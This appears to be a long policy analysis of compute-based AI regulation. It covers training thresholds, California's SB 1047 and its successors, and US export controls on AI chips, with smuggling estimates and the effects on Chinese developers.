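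Distributed training by a large company does little to undermine computing power as a measure. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would be expensive and very visible. The company would still have one total to report. The danger is that a developer might split a run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough to report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and "structuring" is also the legal term for splitting bank deposits to avoid a report. As with bank deposits, the remedy is for the regulator to add up the reports from different companies.

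Decentralised training is physically difficult because chips training a model together must regularly exchange the changes each has made to the weights. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic by rounding off the updates and letting each group of chips work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. But the groups' copies of the model diverge while they work alone, which wastes some of the computation. With 10,000 participants, the run might need six times as much compute for the same result.

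These networks are still small. At the end of 2025 the largest active one performed about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, so a 10^26 run would have taken it three and a half years even if no computation were wasted. The biggest decentralised models had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading ones. But the compute used in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

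Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long, because somebody has to supply the machines. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below 10^26. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and that much money could build a site capable of a frontier run, but people join the network because it pays them. A decentralised AI project of that size would also have to find a way to pay its participants, and regulators might be able to trace the payments.

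A developer might also try to hide a training run by splitting it among many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses what governments could do if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model that way. They could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them. It warns that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks. Each measure would also reach further into ordinary computing.

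### The price of watching customers

Cloud companies hold other people's medical records, legal files and trade secrets, and governments should not be able to look through them in search of training runs. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial information and excessive concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. They propose excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing, developing monitoring methods that protect privacy, and controlling compute only where the danger is serious enough to justify acting in advance.

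At a high threshold the intrusion can be small, because the bill alone rules out nearly everyone:

operations ≤ chips × seconds × peak speed

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^24 operations, even at the 8-bit speed. That is a twentieth of 10^26, so the cloud company can rule the customer out without looking at what they were doing. A few customers will have rented enough computing power to pass 10^26, but the bill can't show whether they did. They may have been forecasting the weather or serving a chatbot rather than training a model, so an inspector will have to ask questions and perhaps examine records.

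This changes if a government lowers the threshold to keep up with efficiency. Suppose it wants to cover a model that needed 10^26 operations to train three years ago and now needs 4.6 × 10^23. A customer who rented 450 chips for a month, for about $760,000, could have trained it, and a bill for 100 chips would not be enough to rule a customer out. Inspectors would have to ask about the work of universities, hospitals and many ordinary companies, most of which have never trained a language model. This loss of privacy limits how low the threshold can go, and dangerous models may eventually take less computing power to train than that limit.

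### How long a threshold lasts

A fixed threshold goes wrong in both directions. As budgets grow, it covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and as efficiency improves, it misses models that match yesterday's frontier. Suppose that some dangerous ability first appears in a model that took F₀ operations to train, and the threshold is T. The time until another developer can train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold is:

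t = ln(F₀ / T) / ln g

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If a dangerous ability had first appeared in a model of that size, the thresholds would have covered it for this long:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
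| 6 times | 11 months | 2.2 years |

The lower threshold lasts longer but covers many more harmless models. These figures assume that each developer must develop the ability independently. If the first company publishes its weights, or a foreign rival does so a few months later, the period ends at once for anyone who can run the model.

With a 10^26 threshold, a government can expect to hear about the first company to reach a new ability, and probably the next few, for about one to two years. That is enough time to test the models, warn software companies and prepare defences, but the threshold alone isn't enough to keep the ability rare. A rule meant to do that would also have to limit who can obtain chips.

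## Worked case: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 had caused more controversy than any other state effort to regulate AI up to then, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after winning some amendments. The opponents put many of their arguments in writing, so we can check how often they claimed that AI is just mathematics.

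State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who introduced the bill, kept revising it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, among others. Midha's interview appeared on 19 June and a16z sent Wiener its detailed objections on 2 August, so both addressed earlier versions than the one Governor Newsom vetoed.

### The final text

Under the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom, a "covered model" had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the lowest rental prices considered in Step 6, a training run just over 10^26 operations costs about $93 million, so the bill would not have covered the model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold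 would have changed only with inflation.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That many operations would cost at least $28 million at the same rental prices, so the $10 million figure in most summaries is a little misleading. A company that spent $15 million on fine-tuning would probably have used too few operations to take on these duties.

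Developers of covered models had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, starting before training
- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- be able to shut down training and every copy they controlled
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

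The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The definition also covered crimes on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, and comparable disasters. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model.

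The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check a customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose whenever the customer rented enough power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut the customer off. But this duty, like the one in Biden's order, applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, so it too would not have covered a run on 10,000 chips. The maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000, or 0.05% of a $100 million rental.

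The attorney general could sue developers. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a bill under which the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, a change Anthropic had requested. The text seems broader than that, because it lists court orders separately and does not make them depend on harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also thinks a court could have ordered a negligent developer to stop before anything went wrong.

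### What the critics objected to

Midha argued that models needing far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the models of 2024, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". His premise is right, but it implies that the bill would have covered too few capable models, because models that need fewer operations fall below the threshold. Falling chip prices would bring more developers above 10^26, but they would still have had to spend $100 million to be covered.

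Midha also asked whether that sum included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final text counts only the cost of computing power, which excludes salaries and data, but it doesn't specify how to treat failed runs.

In its August letter, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would affect start-ups because at least three existing models had exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and the three (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4) had passed it in their original training. If Epoch AI is right that no model exceeded 10^26 operations until Grok-3 in February 2025, the bill would have covered no models at the time of the letter.

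The firm had stronger objections to the July text. Company officers would have had to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and a16z pointed out that this meant swearing to imprecise predictions. The duty to be able to shut down "a covered model" was not clearly limited to copies the developer controlled. The firm also thought that "reasonable assurance" of safety was too vague, and that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests.

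The August amendments dealt with all four complaints. Legislators removed the perjury clause and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. They exempted the safety plans and audit reports from the public records law. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard that courts already use in negligence cases.

Some opponents exaggerated these problems. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings explains that a perjury conviction in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false.

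Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the shutdown clause central to her case against the bill. She argued that programmers would not build on a model that somebody might switch off, and that the clause would cripple open-source development. Brookings treats her open-source claim as an ambiguous reading of the bill, not a clear misrepresentation. Her concern about programmers applies to any hosted model, because its owner can withdraw it with or without a law.

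Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, objected that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Ng also thought that no developer could prevent all misuse of its model, but the final bill required only reasonable care.

| Critic | Objection | Kind of claim | Under the final text |
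|---|---|---|---|
| Midha | Developers will move offshore | Futility | Unresolved |
| a16z | The thresholds will catch start-ups | Cost | Mostly wrong |
| a16z | Perjury, "reasonable assurance" | Vagueness | Removed |
| a16z | Nothing ties the duties to California | Futility | Still true |
| Li | The shutdown duty will kill open source | Cost | Mostly resolved |
| Ng | Regulate applications, not technology | Cost and vagueness | A disagreement about policy |

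### How much of it was mathematics

Very little of the formal opposition relied on the mathematics claim. The letter from a16z does not include it. The letter also does not argue that code is speech, and it cites free-speech cases only in a footnote about vague laws. Midha's comparison of models to databases comes closest to a speech claim.

In September 2024, 228 people signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The letter is about open-source development, investment and small businesses. Of the roughly 75 signatories who added a real message of their own, two mentioned mathematics. Rohan Tandon wrote that AI is at its core "math and statistics", and Ron Williams, who runs the company Kindo, complained about "Regulating how much math can be used". Williams described a compute threshold fairly accurately, but a speed limit also regulates a number, and people don't usually consider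 it a restriction on arithmetic.

The signatories' other arguments that regulation would be futile were about evasion. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, recalled the failed encryption controls of the 1990s and announced that his company had begun moving its offices out of California. Varun Mathur of Hyperspace argued that models merely compress data, so their makers deserve the legal immunity that search engines have for other people's content. Most of the other signatories worried about innovation, competition with China or the loss of open models.

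The mathematics claim was easier to find in informal debate. A commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *In Support of SB 1047* argued that language models are only "arrays of floating-point numbers" and therefore cannot be dangerous. Aaronson, who had worked at OpenAI for two years, replied that programmers already used such models to write production code, some of which would soon run dams and power stations. He added that anyone who thinks models are harmless should not mind a liability rule that takes effect only after harm.

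His last point is persuasive about penalties but leaves out the cost of complying. A developer of a harmless model would still have paid for plans, tests and audits. Mowshowitz expected an audit to cost under $500,000, which is less than 0.5% of the cost of the training compute for the cheapest covered model. He based this estimate only on a thinly traded prediction market, but even an audit ten times as expensive would have cost less than 5% as much as that compute.

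### Liability for open weights

The strongest remaining objection concerns developers who publish their model weights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable for models "they directly control". That limit applied to the shutdown duty but not to the duty not to release a dangerous model. The release duty also covered the risk from modified copies, and the safety plan had to explain how the developer had tested for such modifications.

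Two readers of Aaronson's post explained why this was a problem. Aaron Roth asked whether a developer had to evaluate every model that someone could make from its weights with $9.9 million of fine-tuning. Nick Moran noted that other kinds of modification, such as combining the model with outside software, had no spending limit. He could not see how a developer could guard against them, even in principle, except by keeping the weights private.

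Aaronson answered with an example. A developer finds that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the refusals with a day's computing, and a third person uses the model to start a pandemic. Aaronson thinks the developer shares the blame if it knew that publication would lead to this, and that a law that stopped it from publishing would have "the intended effect". The premise that safeguards are easy to remove is realistic, since Brookings cites a case in which people removed them from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

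Mowshowitz emphasises how much a plaintiff would have had to prove: that the harm was catastrophic, that the model contributed materially to it, and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. He argues that negligence law already imposes much the same duty. The bill therefore did not ban open-weight models, and a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous could have published as before.

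But the defenders' answers don't remove the uncertainty for a developer whose tests give a mixed result. Only a judge or jury could tell it whether its care had been reasonable, perhaps after a disaster. A company hosting a model with the same results could release it cautiously, watch its users and withdraw it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who supported the bill, told critics that the harm from open models can be irreversible. That is a good reason for a stricter test before publication, but also a reason to tell developers clearly what the test is.

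The text was also unclear about cheap fine-tuning, the case that worried Aaronson. Mowshowitz's guide treats the original developer as responsible for any fine-tune costing under $10 million. But the bill's literal definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $600 would have been neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have relied on other clauses to reach the same result as Mowshowitz, but a developer planning a release would have had to guess whether it was responsible for such copies.

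In a message attached to the *Open Letter*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else's precautions, which would make new approaches to safety risky. The bill did give companies some reason to copy, because a court judging reasonable care would have considered how a developer's plan compared with those of similar developers. But the same comparison would have favoured a developer whose plan was better than its rivals', so the problem is real but probably smaller than Chilson suggests.

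### The bill and the six steps

| Step | Result for SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| 1. Mathematics | Passes, since it governs training, releasing and renting, and demands no impossible proof |
| 2. Speech | Probably passes, with open-weight release the weakest point |
| 3. Evasion | Mixed, with few companies to watch but serious consequences if one ignores the rules |
| 4. Copying | Useful before release, with almost no effect on copies afterwards |
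| 5. Moving | Weak as written, but easy to improve |
| 6. Computing power | Good for choosing which models to test, poor at covering cheaper successors |

SB 1047 was meant to prevent even a single catastrophe, so it could not tolerate many evaders, yet its largest penalties applied after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. Much of its preventive effect would therefore have come from publicity. Mowshowitz calls it mainly a transparency bill, because outsiders could have read each safety plan and complained about a bad one before anybody was hurt. That would have required somebody to read the plans and the company to care about criticism, which is reasonable to expect with a company like Google but not with a developer that has decided to hide.

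The fifth step points to a flaw that the August amendments did not fix. a16z noted that the bill covered developers whether or not they did business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its territory. The final text still defines a developer simply as a person who trains a covered model. One reader of Mowshowitz's guide asked whether California would have any power over a Texas company that trained its model in Texas and had no employees in California.

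Aaronson's reply to the general worry was that virtually every leading AI company has its headquarters in California or does a lot of business there. But Wiener could have avoided the question by applying the duties to anyone who offered a model to Californians, just as the state's pork law applies to anyone who sells pork there. Foreign developers who ignored California would still have been out of reach.

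The exclusion for publicly available information partly accounted for foreign models. If a Chinese model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations gave ordinary people the same dangerous instructions, an American developer could have argued that its own model added nothing. The developer's liability would then have shrunk as smaller models became more capable. But the exclusion would not have applied if the Chinese model was itself above the thresholds, because the information had to be available from a source other than a covered model.

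Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027, at which point the dollar threshold would have determined which models the bill covered. The rise in chip rental prices during 2026 makes that forecast doubtful. Even so, as training became more efficient, equally capable models would have cost less than $100 million to train, and the bill would no longer have covered them. The state agency could not have prevented this, because it could change the operations threshold but not the dollar one.

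### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although the Assembly had passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1. In his message to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the use of size to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

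The complaints that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much are consistent if the underlying objection is that size is a poor measure of danger, which is also Sara Hooker's argument against compute thresholds. The first complaint is stronger, especially for biological models. The second overlooks that the bill mostly asked for one assessment of each model, not a check every time a customer used it to write an email.

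Neither reason is a futility argument in the sense of the four claims. Newsom did not argue that governments cannot regulate mathematics, that copying defeats all rules or that the companies would leave. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and needed enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He came closest to a futility argument when he worried that smaller models would fall below the threshold, but that is a reason to add other tests to a size rule.

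Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight" of large corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* replies that the "safeguards and policies" Newsom described in his veto message mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair summary of the paperwork requirements, but it omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which worried open-weight developers most.

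### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. He evidently did not object to every use of a size threshold. SB 53 changed the consequences of exceeding the threshold. Unlike SB 1047, it has no general ban on releasing risky models, no shutdown duty, no compulsory audits and no identity checks by cloud companies.

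Instead, the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

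The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. This largely answers the complaint about start-ups, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model and avoid those duties.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same two thresholds. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

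SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and leading developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The accusation doesn't establish a violation, but the watchdog could make it only because OpenAI had published a commitment to compare with its conduct. The dispute also depended on how OpenAI had worded its framework, which shows a weakness of letting companies write the standards they must meet.

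Opponents have also tried to remove state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Wiener himself told critics that he would welcome a strong federal law, Kohler reported, and SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that displaced it.

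## Worked case: United States controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The mathematics and speech claims have little force against a rule on hardware, so opponents of these controls rarely raise them. They argue instead that the chips reach China anyway, or that Chinese companies will make their own. Defenders reply that Chinese developers keep complaining of shortages. Both sides can be right, because some restricted chips can reach China while the country still has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

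### The limits and the chips designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, as BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts, along with some of the equipment for making chips. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. The limit on calculating speed used a score that BIS now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

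TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its score of about 15,800, well over the limit of 4,800. The other limit, 600 gigabytes a second, applied to how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that had slower links but calculated just as fast in the number formats AI uses.

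BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on links and restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, as well as weaker chips that pack their performance into a small area of silicon. The limit was 2,400 for a chip as dense as the H20, Nvidia's next design for China.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since 2022 |
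| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Legal under the 2022 rule, restricted in 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Legal under the 2022 rule, restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal under the 2023 rule, restricted from April to July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

A companion rule in 2023 tightened the controls on chip-making tools. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more foreign-made equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to much of the world and to some model weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce it.

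### Loosening and tightening since 2025

The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and dropped the requirement in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. BIS began to review H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* in the Financial Express, a company could ship to China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States before they were shipped.

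EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that records a House committee released in November 2026 list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped". The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which was already on a Pentagon list of companies accused of aiding China's military, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* points out that the United States never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation after the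 H200.

The latest rule concerns rented computing power. BIS used to treat renting out chips as a service rather than an export, so a Chinese company could generally train a model in a Malaysian data centre without breaking the law. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million TPP:

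12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

By Step 6's lower estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 46 million chip-hours, so 760 H100s would need almost seven years. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers based in the United States. If a foreign customer will not explain who uses its data centre, the exporter must resolve that before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

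The rule may not survive unchanged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it, because BIS had supported a bill to grant such powers that Congress never passed. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the rule a landmark but notes that it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Trump soon afterwards pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for sales to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, expects American policy to settle between making deals with Beijing and strict enforcement.

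### How many chips get through

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%). The researchers extrapolated from press reports and also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. In testimony to a House committee, the analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

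A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), shows why the ranges are so wide. Epoch AI listed public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators have surely missed others, so:

total smuggled = alleged × share that arrived / share detected

If half of them arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is 564,000. With 80% detection it falls to 176,000, and with 10% it rises to 1.4 million. Epoch AI combined a fuller version of this calculation with a count of sellers inside China and estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

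Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other case, reporters reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Neither allegation is proven, and if both were mostly wrong, the estimate would rest almost entirely on the count of sellers.

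| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2025 | Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Institute for Progress | Smuggled, as a share of China's 2026 supply | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress | Rented abroad, as a share of China's 2026 supply | Nearly a quarter |
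| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented abroad, as a share of China's supply | About a fifth |

The shares attributed to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, come from Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put the rented share above a third, but it lowered the figure after rebuilding its model. It thinks rented chips matter disproportionately because they sit in larger clusters, and estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models.

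*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest smuggling figure, claiming that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio for OpenAI's fleet in Step 6, that would be roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though newer chips would change the ratio. Even the lowest of these estimates means that thousands of chips evaded the controls.

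### DeepSeek's chips and its $5.6 million

Many people took DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, as proof that the controls had failed. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in February 2025 R1 trailed the best American model by only 5 points on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Calling these chips "export-grade" is misleading, because an H800 calculates as fast as an H100. It differs mainly in having slower links between chips, which DeepSeek's engineers partly made up for with custom low-level code. BIS restricted the H800 more than a year before V3 appeared, but companies could keep using the chips they already owned. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but weaker evidence about the 2023 limits, because DeepSeek didn't depend on chips designed to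 comply with them.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the cost of training as follows:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training of V3. By the report's own account, it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek used its own hardware but based the figure on an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. Buying 2,048 chips would cost $51 million at $25,000 each, which is about the manufacturer's price for an H100 in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. In 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of training V3. The $5.6 million therefore isn't comparable with an American company's annual spending on AI, which covers far more than one training run.

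DeepSeek's V3 was still a cheap model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adapted with compliant chips and more efficient models. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too, on many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

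### Chinese chips and Huang's argument

Huang has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and shipment figures seem to support him. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by the Russian site iXBT in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

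These figures count chips regardless of how powerful they are. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its main new chip has about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300:

1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28

They round this to 25 times less computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the gap between the best chips at about five times instead of seven. Both expect that gap to exceed 17 times by 2027. Nvidia sells to the whole world, though, so Huawei could meet much of China's demand long before it matched Nvidia's output.

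Part of Huawei's earlier growth came from silicon it obtained despite the controls. The Decoder reported an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million pieces of AI silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei has since relied on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced tools. Memory is now the tightest limit, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. In May 2026 Huawei announced a way of stacking circuits that it says will let it make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC plans to mass-produce such chips in 2028.

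Huang's argument is strongest on software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Engineers who can't get Nvidia chips have more reason to fix Huawei's software, and the money they spend on Huawei's chips pays for its next design.

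But Beijing was going to encourage domestic chipmaking anyway. It restricted the H20 and the H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale, so it evidently prefers building up its own industry to having more chips now. As long as SMIC and the memory makers limit how many chips Huawei can produce, extra orders cannot raise its output much. Huang's warning would fit a ban on chips alone much better than it fits the present combination of chip and tool controls. His company has billions of dollars at stake, though that doesn't make him wrong.

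### Does China have less computing power?

Chinese executives say they are short of computing power. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts after the November rule that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Lin cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company could go from releasing a major model every six months to taking more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to explain a late product, but telling investors about one hurts the company's share price. Some of the delay may instead come from American companies blocking Chinese developers from distilling their models.

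Prices are better evidence because they reflect the controls' effect on companies that comply. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at answering users' questions than its score suggests. Smugglers' customers also pay more. One order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, twice the manufacturer's price. Levchenko and colleagues judged measures against spammers by the costs they imposed, and by that standard the chip controls have affected even buyers who evade them.

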